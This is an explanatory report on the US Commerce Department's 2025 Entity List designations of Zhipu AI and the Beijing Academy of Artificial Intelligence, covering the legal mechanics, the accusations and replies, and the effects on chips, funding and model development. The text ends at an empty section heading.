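# The US Entity List designations of Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

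## The Entity List, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which US-controlled items can be exported only with a licence. Zhipu is a Beijing company that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. On 25 March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company with an office on the same floor as BAAI. US officials linked all of them to China's military modernisation.

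The label "Beijing-backed" loosely fits both Zhipu and BAAI. Beijing's city government created BAAI. The city and two of its districts held just under 5 percent of Zhipu, through three funds that bought their shares in the last two months of 2024.

### How a body gets onto the list

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a foreign entity has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS does not have to show that anyone broke a law. It also publishes little of its evidence. The January rule (Federal Register, 2025) gives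 one sentence of reasons for all ten Zhipu companies.

The End-User Review Committee decides which entities are listed. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding an entity takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep a company on the list. In the same January rule, the committee removed three Indian entities, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, and BIS said this would ease energy cooperation with India. This suggests that diplomacy can matter as much to a removal as the listed entity's conduct.

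BIS issues these rules without advance notice or public comment because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual procedure. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, and the March rule took effect three days before publication. The only exception was for goods already in transit. Shipments aboard a carrier on 16 January could proceed until 18 February, and those aboard on 25 March could proceed until 24 April.

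### What a listing changes

Whether an export needs a licence normally depends on what the item is and which country it is going to. Ordinary commercial goods, which fall into a residual class called EAR99, can go to most countries without one. The listings of Zhipu and BAAI, however, require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, whether it is an AI chip or an American-made office laptop. The requirement applies whenever the listed body is the buyer, the end user or a consignee. It also covers goods that have already left the United States, so a distributor in Shanghai needs a licence to resell an American server to Zhipu.

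BIS reviews license applications for both bodies under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve. BIS's March rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), applies a stricter "policy of denial" to six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. BAAI's entry, unlike Zhipu's, is marked with footnote 4, which extends the license requirement to certain foreign-made items.

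Most of the legal risk falls on the seller, who is strictly liable for a violation. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, and the maximum criminal penalty was $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. A buyer who solicits or helps with a violation is also liable.

When BIS listed Zhipu, its guidance was that a listing applied only to the legal entity it named, and not to parents, subsidiaries or sister companies unless they were also listed. This mattered for Zhipu because BIS had named five of its subsidiaries in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, but not Beijing Knowledge Xingyao or Tianjin Knowledge Atlas. Zhipu had set up those two in autumn 2024, and by the end of 2025 it counted them as its principal subsidiaries.

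### Other US restrictions

Reports on Chinese technology companies often run several US "blacklists" together. They do quite different things.

| Measure | Who runs it | What it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Commerce Department (BIS) | Supplying the listed body with items subject to the EAR without a licence |
| SDN list ("specially designated nationals") | Treasury | Practically all dealings between Americans and the listed party, whose US assets the Treasury also freezes |
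| List of Chinese military companies | Defense Department | Defense Department contracts with the listed companies since June 2026, and from June 2027 purchases of their products through other suppliers |
| Outbound investment rule | Treasury | Certain American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum firms, whether or not any list names them |

An Entity List entry controls what goes to the listed organization. It does not by itself stop an American company from buying Zhipu's services or an American fund from holding its shares. American scientists can also still talk to BAAI, as long as they share no technology subject to the EAR, which does not cover published research.

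Zhipu, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology in English, excluded US buyers from its share offering when it prepared to list in Hong Kong in December 2025. It cited US securities law and the outbound investment rule, which had taken effect in January 2025. The Entity List, which is easily confused with these investment restrictions, was not a reason for the exclusion.

### Zhipu before the listing

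Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Its founders, including Tsinghua professor Tang Jie and current chairman Liu Debing, registered the company in June 2019 with RMB 10 million of capital.

In 2020 Zhipu began work on what it calls the General Language Model, or GLM, and it has named its main models after it. GLM-10B, with ten billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), came out in 2021. In August 2022 Zhipu released GLM-130B as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The company released the chatbot model ChatGLM and a small open version of it in March 2023, and GLM-4 in 2024. By the time of the listing, Zhipu also had models for writing code and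 making video, and an "agent" that operates a phone or computer for the user.

Zhipu sold its models mostly to institutions, both private companies and public bodies. In 2024 about 84 percent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own hardware, which suits organisations with sensitive data. One of its public-sector systems monitors city bus traffic and estimates arrival times. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked Zhipu second by revenue among all Chinese model developers that year, with 6.6 percent of the market, and first among independent developers. But the market was small, and Zhipu's 2024 revenue was RMB 312 million. It spent RMB 2.2 billion on research and development that year and lost nearly RMB 3 billion.

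Investors covered the gap with RMB 8.36 billion over eight funding rounds before Zhipu went public, including about RMB 5.9 billion in rounds completed by the end of 2024. The shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Six months later the company changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. but kept its Chinese name, according to ITHome's *智谱：公司英文名称已变更为Z.AI Co,Ltd* (2026).

### BAAI before the listing

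BAAI is about seven months older than Zhipu. Beijing Daily reports that the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the government of Haidian, the district home to Tsinghua and Peking universities, launched it in November 2018. The mayor and the national science minister attended the opening. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, described BAAI as the latest in a series of new city research institutions, after one for brain science and one for quantum information, all under the "direction and support" of the city and Haidian governments. Its first dean, Huang Tiejun, was a computer scientist at Peking University.

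Companies and universities joined BAAI from the start. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, names Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the backers, along with Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan and Xiaomi. Through its main early programme, BAAI aimed to sign up 300 leading scientists over three years and pay them to work on whatever they liked, though Huang said that they could not choose topics on an unpublished "negative list".

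BAAI seems not to have reached 300 scholars. DigiChina counted 65 in January 2020, and three years after BAAI's founding Beijing Daily reported 94, all part-time, alongside more than 160 full-time staff. By then BAAI had helped to publish over 1,470 papers and had built Wudao, a language model with more than a trillion parameters that was for a time its best-known work. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (Jiang, 2024) noted that several Wudao researchers went on to run AI start-ups.

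BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. They were among the first such guidelines from a Chinese body with government backing. Later that year BAAI held the first of its annual conferences, which drew about 1,500 people, including more than 100 leading experts from China, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, opened the 2025 conference, ten weeks after the US listing, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

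### What the city put in

The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission, which launched BAAI, is a department of the municipal government. It shares its offices with the body that administers Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, according to the commission's 2026 budget disclosure, *2026年度部门预算信息公开*. Huang told the 2019 conference, in remarks published by the news site Huanqiu, that BAAI has operated under rules the city wrote in 2018 to support "new-type" research institutions. In practice, BAAI is a municipal project, even though companies and universities helped to found it.

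The city's spending on BAAI is harder to determine. DigiChina mentioned government funding and government data but gave no sum. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that BAAI promised each of its scholars more than RMB 500,000 a year, which would come to at least RMB 32 million annually for the 65 scholars of January 2020. A Haidian policy posted by the Beijing Municipal Government (2020) described an RMB 2 billion fund, to be launched with BAAI, for companies started by AI scientists. Because the fund was only a plan and was meant for start-ups, it is weak evidence of BAAI's own budget.

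The amounts for Zhipu are exact. The municipal money came from three investment funds, one under the city and two under its districts. The commission was not a shareholder.

| Fund | Controlled by | Date | Invested (RMB) | Stake at the end of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing AI industry investment fund | Beijing city | November 2024 | 200 million | 1.28% |
| Zhongguancun Science City fund | Haidian District | December 2024 | 500 million | 2.28% |
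| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing District | December 2024 | 300 million | 1.37% |

Together they paid RMB 1 billion for 4.9 percent of the company, about a sixth of what Zhipu had raised by then. They invested late, after six rounds worth RMB 2.6 billion. Companies owned by or linked to Ant Group, the payments firm, had put in RMB 600 million. Meituan had invested RMB 300 million, Tencent RMB 200 million, and Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, RMB 213 million. The founders and their holding vehicles kept control, and still held 33 percent of the shares just before the flotation.

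Governments other than Beijing's also had stakes in Zhipu. The largest investment of 2024, RMB 950 million for 4.3 percent, came from a fund in neighbouring Tianjin. Companies under one of that city's districts owned about two-thirds of the fund. On this measure, Tianjin backed Zhipu almost as much as Beijing did. The sum equals the registered capital of the Tianjin subsidiary that Zhipu had set up two months earlier, which suggests that Tianjin was paying for a local presence. Another shareholder has Zhongguancun in its name, but the national pension reserve owns almost all of it, so its investment counts as central government money.

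An older link probably runs through BAAI. Tang Jie led BAAI's centre for open data research while he was building up Zhipu. The investor in Zhipu's first funding round, in 2021, was Beijing Chuangxin Zhiyuan, which received about 5 percent of the shares in exchange for intellectual property valued at RMB 20.4 million. Zhiyuan is BAAI's Chinese name, and the investor's full name translates to something close to "Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology", the company that BIS listed alongside BAAI in March 2025. If the two are the same, a firm linked to BAAI owned part of Zhipu more than three years before any of the municipal funds did, and still held 0.23 percent just before the flotation.

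## The US accusations and the Chinese replies

BIS explained the Zhipu listing in one sentence and the BAAI listing in two. The charges are similar, but BIS accused BAAI of more.

| | Zhipu and nine subsidiaries | BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration | 25 March 2025, in the first listings of President Trump's second term |
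| Link to the military | They "advance" China's military modernisation | They acquired or tried to acquire US items "in support of" it |
| Activity | "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" | Developing large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes" |
| US goods | None mentioned | Mentioned, but not identified |
| Contract, customer, shipment or military unit | None named | None named |

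The legal test allowed BIS to list either body for a risk that it might help the military in the future. BIS wrote that both were already doing so, but it published no evidence that an outsider could check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave slightly more detail about other companies in the same two rules. In January, according to the Federal Register, it accused Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics of helping to develop lithography technology for advanced chip factories. In March, it linked four manufacturers to China's exascale supercomputers and to Sugon, a server maker already on the list. Those explanations are also short, but in each one BIS identified a technology or a business partner, which it did not do for Zhipu.

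### Zhipu's reply

"Integration" is the hardest word to interpret in the Zhipu charge because BIS did not specify what Zhipu was integrating its research into. If BIS meant weapons or command systems, it was accusing Zhipu of direct military work. If BIS meant only that Zhipu turns research into products that an army could also use, the charge would fit almost any leading Chinese model developer. BIS did not list DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba that day, which suggests that it meant something more specific, but it has not published an explanation.

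In the press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the Entity List a tool to "shape behavior" and warned of consequences for supporting China's military modernisation. A company that wanted to change its behaviour would need to know which behaviour had put it on the list, and Zhipu could not have learned that from either document.

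Zhipu responded on 15 January, before the rule took effect. It "strongly" opposed the decision and said the decision "lacks factual basis", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' newsletter post *Zhipu AI*. Most of the statement recounts the company's history, including its origins at Tsinghua, the GLM models, and a chatbot that it said had helped tens of millions of people in China. Zhipu said that the listing would not materially affect its business because it had "end-to-end core large-model technologies". It also promised to continue competing internationally and to follow the highest safety standards.

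Zhipu did not mention the military, so it neither denied having military customers nor explained any work for them. It also did not ask BIS to remove it from the list. A company that did not know the evidence against it might well issue such a general denial, but the denial is as hard to check as the US accusation.

The headline of the Geopolitechs post describes Zhipu as "not relying" on American large-model technology, which overstates what Zhipu wrote. A company can have its own models without having its own chips. The post also reported that Zhipu's entry carries footnote 4, but only BAAI's does.

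### BAAI's reply

The part of the BAAI charge about acquiring US items is boilerplate. In its press release for the March listings, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), BIS used nearly the same words for 27 other Chinese entities, which it connected with activities such as hypersonic weapons development. Readers can therefore learn little from the wording about what BAAI bought, or whether it bought anything.

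The claim about models and chips "for defense purposes" is more specific, but BIS worded it differently in the press release, which grouped BAAI with Inspur's subsidiaries and the Sugon suppliers. It accused all 12 of developing AI, supercomputers and chips for Chinese users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". Selling to a company with military ties is a weaker charge than building something for defence. The press release may be a loose summary of a rule about 12 different bodies, and only the rule has legal force.

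The chip accusation is puzzling because BAAI is known for models, datasets and software, not for designing processors. BIS made the accusation against BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology jointly, so the chip work may be mainly the company's. Their entries list units B201D-1 and B201C-1 on the third floor of Building 8, 1 Zhongguancun East Road. Zhipu's entry lists Building 9 at the same street number. The addresses are consistent with the likely shareholding link between Zhipu and BAAI's associates, but they are not evidence that any of the three did military work.

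BAAI's reply was angrier than Zhipu's. BAAI said it was "shocked" that BIS had listed "a private non-profit scientific research institution", called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", and asked the US authorities to withdraw it (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also argued that the listing had damaged open cooperation in AI worldwide (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*).

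BAAI's description of itself as "non-profit" is not disputed, but "private" is more doubtful. Chen translated the word as "non-governmental", and the original is probably *minban*, which Chinese law uses for organisations registered outside the state's own system of institutions. If so, BAAI was describing its legal form. Calling BAAI "private" is still misleading without adding that the city government created it, which readers of the English statement would not guess.

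BIS's charge remains unproven. City governments in China support much civilian research, so being founded by one does not make an institute a military supplier. BAAI weakened its credibility by leaving out the city's role, but the omission is only indirect evidence of whether it built anything for the armed forces.

BAAI's better argument is its openness. It said that its research was publicly accessible and that it took part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). By its own count, it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and the models had been downloaded more than 600 million times. This record shows that much of BAAI's work is public, but the institute could also be doing secret work, and the Chinese military can download an open model as easily as anyone else. In the passages these three outlets quoted,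 BAAI did not address the American purchases or the chips.

### Public evidence of military links

BIS has not published its evidence, but others have published good evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, buys AI from commercial companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 2,800 award notices for AI-related PLA contracts, dated 2023 and 2024. Most of the suppliers that won contracts repeatedly came from outside the traditional state-owned defence industry.

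The study makes it plausible that a company like Zhipu would have military buyers, because it mostly installs models on customers' own machines, as a secretive customer would want. But a pattern across hundreds of suppliers cannot establish what one of them did. The study also makes BIS's silence a little harder to excuse. The PLA publishes some of its contract awards, so BIS could have cited one, if it had one, without exposing an intelligence source.

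OpenAI's June 2025 report *Chinese Progress at the Front* described frequent contact between Zhipu's leaders and Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang, and an effort to sell Chinese AI systems to governments in emerging markets. It also put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's own accounts, which show that all investors, including private and Saudi ones, contributed a total of RMB 8.36 billion (about $1.2 billion) before the flotation.

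OpenAI competes with Zhipu for some of those government customers, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Even if every detail is right, the report doesn't support BIS's claim, because meeting the premier and selling to foreign ministries are signs of political favour, not of military work. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) had already called Zhipu's closeness to the government "double-edged" two days after the announcement. The state money and contacts that helped Zhipu grow also made US officials more suspicious of it.

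In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party came closer to a specific military claim. They titled one annex "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", after the branch of the Chinese military responsible for cyber operations. BIS had not named a branch. The annex is no more than a page long, but the committees also added a classified annex, so they may hold evidence that they have not published. Their findings cannot show what BIS knew in January 2025, because their investigation began in April 2026, more than a year after the listing.

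There is less public evidence against BAAI than against Zhipu, although BIS made the more detailed accusation against BAAI. BAAI's ties to the Beijing city government are well documented, but that government is civilian, and BIS has published no example of the defence models or chips it said BAAI had developed.

### The Chinese government's replies

The Chinese government protested quickly on both occasions but answered neither charge in detail. On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Ministry condemned a week of American measures, including chip controls, a ban on Chinese software in connected cars and a security review of drones. China Daily's *US sanctions, containment, suppression will not hinder China's progress* (2025) carried the statement. The ministry complained of sanctions on "multiple Chinese companies" without naming Zhipu, and predicted the pressure would strengthen China's self-reliance.

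The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about chip controls by accusing the United States of "economic coercion and bullying" and of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2025* (2025). He did not mention Zhipu either.

In March a Reuters reporter asked Guo about the new listings and whether China would retaliate. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2025* (2025), Guo called them an abuse of the Entity List, "typical hegemonism" and a serious violation of international law. This time Guo did reject the accusation, saying that Washington "falsely accuses China" of acting against US national security, but the answer covered dozens of entities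 and did not mention BAAI. Guo promised "necessary steps" without specifying any. CGTN's *China opposes U.S. addition of Chinese entities to export control list* (2025) reported that the Commerce Ministry accused the United States on the same day of depriving other countries of their right to develop.

On 14 January, China put seven American companies, including the weapons maker Anduril, on its own "unreliable entity list", and it added four more the next day. The listing barred them from trading with China or making new investments there. These sanctions were not retaliation over Zhipu. The official notices, which Geopolitechs translated, give arms sales to Taiwan as the reason, and China listed the first seven companies a day before BIS announced the Zhipu decision. The sanctions were part of a wider exchange of restrictions at the end of the Biden administration.

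The ministries have since used much the same language. When the Pentagon added several companies to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, the Commerce Ministry responded in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Department of War's Inclusion*, again accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". It named none of the companies in its opening protest. These statements are good evidence of how Beijing views American export policy in general, but they provide almost no evidence about what Zhipu or BAAI did.

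### Later accusations

By 2026 US officials had a second complaint about Zhipu, and it had little to do with the Chinese military. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Zhipu and five other Chinese companies, but not BAAI, of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By mid-2026 Zhipu had collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had also drawn on a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

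The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale and to the use of resellers to get around American companies' terms of use and regional restrictions. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

This accusation is more specific than the one in the BIS rule because it identifies American models and an approximate quantity of data. If true, it also weakens Zhipu's claim to have all the core technology it needs, but it does not show that the claim was false when Zhipu made it. The agencies said that the six companies' campaigns, taken as a group, had begun by late 2024, but the dated detail about Zhipu is from a year and a half after its statement.

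China's Commerce Ministry had rejected such accusations in July, before the advisory came out. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it called them baseless and a form of "AI hegemonism". It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and pointed out that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models.

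The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out very soon after the leading American ones, apparently to suggest that there is no time to copy them. This is not a strong argument, because a developer can collect answers from an American model within weeks of its release, while competitors are still preparing the next one. The ministry's point that American companies do the same is better, although it is a charge of double standards rather than a denial.

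The House committees also raised concerns about what Zhipu's models can do. In their November report, the chairmen cited an unnamed American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. They said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, had identified it as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. Such capabilities give Washington a reason to worry about Zhipu whoever its customers are. But the model appeared long after the listing, so it cannot have been the "advanced artificial intelligence research" that BIS meant.

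### Requests for removal

A listed body can apply to the End-User Review Committee for removal, and the committee used that procedure to take the three Indian nuclear entities off the list in January 2025. BAAI made its demand in a public statement, but there is no public sign that it or Zhipu has applied. There is also no public sign that BIS had removed or amended either entry by early December 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee still described Zhipu as an Entity List company on 20 November.

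Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad and made it its official English company name in July 2026. The restriction still applies because it covers the company under any name. However, an exporter that searched the January 2025 rule for "Z.AI" would find nothing, because the original entry gives the company's other names as "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology".

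## Effects on chips, money and model development

The United States was already restricting China's access to its best AI chips before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed either body. On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first of a series of rules restricting sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which came out on the day of Zhipu's listing. A seller also needs a licence to supply an advanced chip to a firm headquartered in China, even if the chip is going to an office in another country.

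The listings therefore had little effect on access to the most advanced chips. They affected access to ordinary goods more, such as American network switches, standard processors and commercial software, which an unlisted Beijing start-up can usually buy without a licence.

A listed company also gains less if the US relaxes its chip controls. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers, but applications to sell to a listed buyer still face a presumption of denial.

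### Footnote 4

US rules cover foreign-made products only in certain situations, for example when controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of the value of a product going to China. Footnote 4 adds another for BAAI. The March 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to section 734.9(e)(2) of the EAR, a "foreign direct product" test that works as follows:

1. The item comes from outside the United States. American-made goods are subject to the EAR anyway.
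2. American technology helped to make it. Either the item is the direct product of specified US-controlled software or technology for electronics, computing or telecommunications, or a factory made it with essential equipment that is itself a direct product of such technology.
3. The seller knows that a footnote 4 body is the buyer, a consignee or the end user. It is also enough to know that the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, equipment or parts that such a body makes, buys or orders. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.
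4. If the item meets all these conditions, it becomes subject to the EAR, and the seller needs a licence.

The test has no performance threshold, so it covers simple chips as well as advanced ones, and almost every chip factory uses American equipment. Read literally, the test even covers a chip that a Shanghai factory makes on American machines and sells to BAAI. US officials would struggle to stop that sale, but a Taiwanese manufacturer with American customers and suppliers has much more reason to obey the rule.

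| What the body wants | Zhipu | BAAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US-made server | Licence needed, presumption of denial | The same |
| An advanced AI chip made in Taiwan with US tools | Licence needed under the general chip controls and the listing | The same, with footnote 4 as a further ground |
| An ordinary chip made in Taiwan with US tools | Usually no licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
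| Computing time in someone else's data centre | No Entity List licence for the rental itself, but the data centre may need one for its chips | The same |

In practice, the two entries differ most in their effect on ordinary foreign-made hardware. Zhipu can usually buy a simple Taiwanese network chip, but a supplier would need a licence to sell one to BAAI. This difference does not give Zhipu access to the best AI chips, because another foreign direct product rule covers those for every Chinese buyer.

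This makes BAAI's entry formally the stricter of the two. The difference would matter most if BAAI were designing chips, as BIS alleged, because a foreign factory would need a licence to manufacture even a modest BAAI design.

### Unlisted subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to close the gap that left Zhipu's newer subsidiaries outside the restrictions by issuing its Affiliates Rule, which it suspended that November. Under the rule, any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed bodies automatically faces Entity List restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Stakes are added together, so a firm owned 35 percent by one listed company and 15 percent by another is covered, according to the compliance-data company Kharon. The rule extends restrictions only to companies that listed bodies own, so Zhipu's listing would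 not affect its investors.

The suspension followed trade talks with China and was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved that date to 10 January 2027, so the rule was not in force in early December 2026. Kharon reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

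Zhipu formed Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian, a wholly owned subsidiary, in June 2026, so the subsidiary could not have appeared in the January 2025 rule. An American company can currently sell it an ordinary server without an Entity List licence, provided the server is not really for Zhipu. An advanced AI chip would still need a licence because Xinpian is a Chinese company. If the suspension ends in January, the ordinary server will need one too, even if BIS does not add Xinpian to the list.

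Xinpian could buy American equipment for its own work, but it may not act as a front for Zhipu. BIS expects sellers to check that goods for an affiliate will not end up with the listed parent, and Zhipu's own compliance policy forbids its unlisted companies to supply the listed ones with items subject to the EAR.

### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

The Entity List governs exports and transfers of items subject to the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2025). A company that rents computing time sends data and gets results back but never receives the servers. BIS similarly concluded in a 2009 opinion that a cloud provider is not the "exporter" of technology that a customer creates on the provider's machines and downloads, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.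 That opinion concerned technology rather than access to chips, so it offers only indirect support for renting to a listed company.

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals for all Chinese organisations, listed or not. It wanted to stop these organisations from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on physical shipments, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

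A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to organisations headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is enough to run a large model for many users, but leading developers train their models on many thousands of chips.

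An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over linked data centres. It also needs a licence if it installs chips for other customers and later switches those chips to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial for goods going to Zhipu or BAAI.

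The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the rule to any "entity" headquartered in China, which includes research institutes such as BAAI as well as companies. The exemption for recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks, is unlikely to help Zhipu or BAAI train large models.

### What Zhipu told investors

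When Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it said in the summary of its draft prospectus that its Entity List designation had caused no material harm because the company "did not rely on any EAR item" between 2022 and mid-2025. Zhipu gave a fuller and more careful explanation in the final prospectus. It said that it had not relied on any "specific" EAR items but had bought hardware containing American AI chips during those years.

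These statements are compatible only if "rely" means something like "could not have managed without", because Zhipu did use American chips. Zhipu also said that it had bought nothing subject to the EAR since August 2023, about 17 months before the listing. If that is right, the listing did not interrupt any such purchases.

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu depended heavily on rented computing. Its five largest suppliers all sold it computing services, for a total of RMB 780 million, which was about half of everything it bought and four times its revenue. Zhipu said that it used Chinese cloud providers whose services were not subject to the EAR. Those providers could still have been running Nvidia chips bought earlier, so the statement is poor evidence that Zhipu could do without American hardware.

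The claim that the Entity List designation did no material harm is more convincing. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than four times what it was a year earlier, and the company said that no important investor, customer or supplier had left because of the designation. It could have faced legal trouble if it had misled investors about this.

But the directors' forecast of no material harm in the near future assumed that the United States would not expand its restrictions, and the November 2026 rule expands them. In the same prospectus, Zhipu named its dependence on other companies' computing as a major risk. How much the rule hurts Zhipu will depend on how many advanced American chips its computing providers use.

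Zhipu also told investors that it wanted to be removed from the Entity List but had not yet applied. It planned to build a record of compliance first.

### Chips and models since the listing

In December 2025 Zhipu said that being unable to buy American AI chips had not hurt it, partly because it did not plan to develop its own AI data centre. Less than seven months later it had reportedly finished one. According to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), the centre contained only Chinese AI chips. Zhipu's shares rose 37 percent amid the reports (Chang, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, 2026).

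The following month, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Zhipu was adding more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Zhipu also said its new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was running entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), a report on a Chinese government-run news site.

The data centre's one gigawatt would provide 10 kilowatts for each of 100,000 chips, several times what a modern AI chip and its cooling need. The figure may describe the site's planned capacity, or much of the site may still have been empty in August. Even so, 100,000 chips would be a large supply for a company that said it had bought no AI chips between its listing and the end of 2025.

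Zhipu kept releasing models after the listing. GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, came out six months later, in July 2025. Frost & Sullivan ranked it third in the world and first in China across 12 benchmarks. GLM-4.6 followed in September, and the GLM-5 series in 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at about a fortieth of the price. Zhipu attributed the low price mainly to design changes that make long texts cheaper to process.

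Most of the evidence about Chinese chips concerns running finished models rather than training them. Before launching GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu let developers try it under the name Ox Alpha without identifying itself as the developer. Chinese chips handled every request, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). The trial processed more than 60 trillion tokens, but it does not show which chips Zhipu used to train the model. Training is a harder test of hardware because thousands of chips have to exchange data reliably for weeks. In January 2026, Zhipu claimed to have trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei chips, though that model is an image generator rather than a flagship language model.

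Computing was also scarce and expensive. In the first half of 2025, the computing fees in Zhipu's cost of sales quadrupled to RMB 36 million, and its cloud business made a small gross loss. In January 2026 the company limited new subscriptions to its coding service because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Price competition may explain part of the cloud loss, and fast-growing developers outside China have also run short of computing, so neither problem is clearly a result of the listing.

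### Zhipu's money

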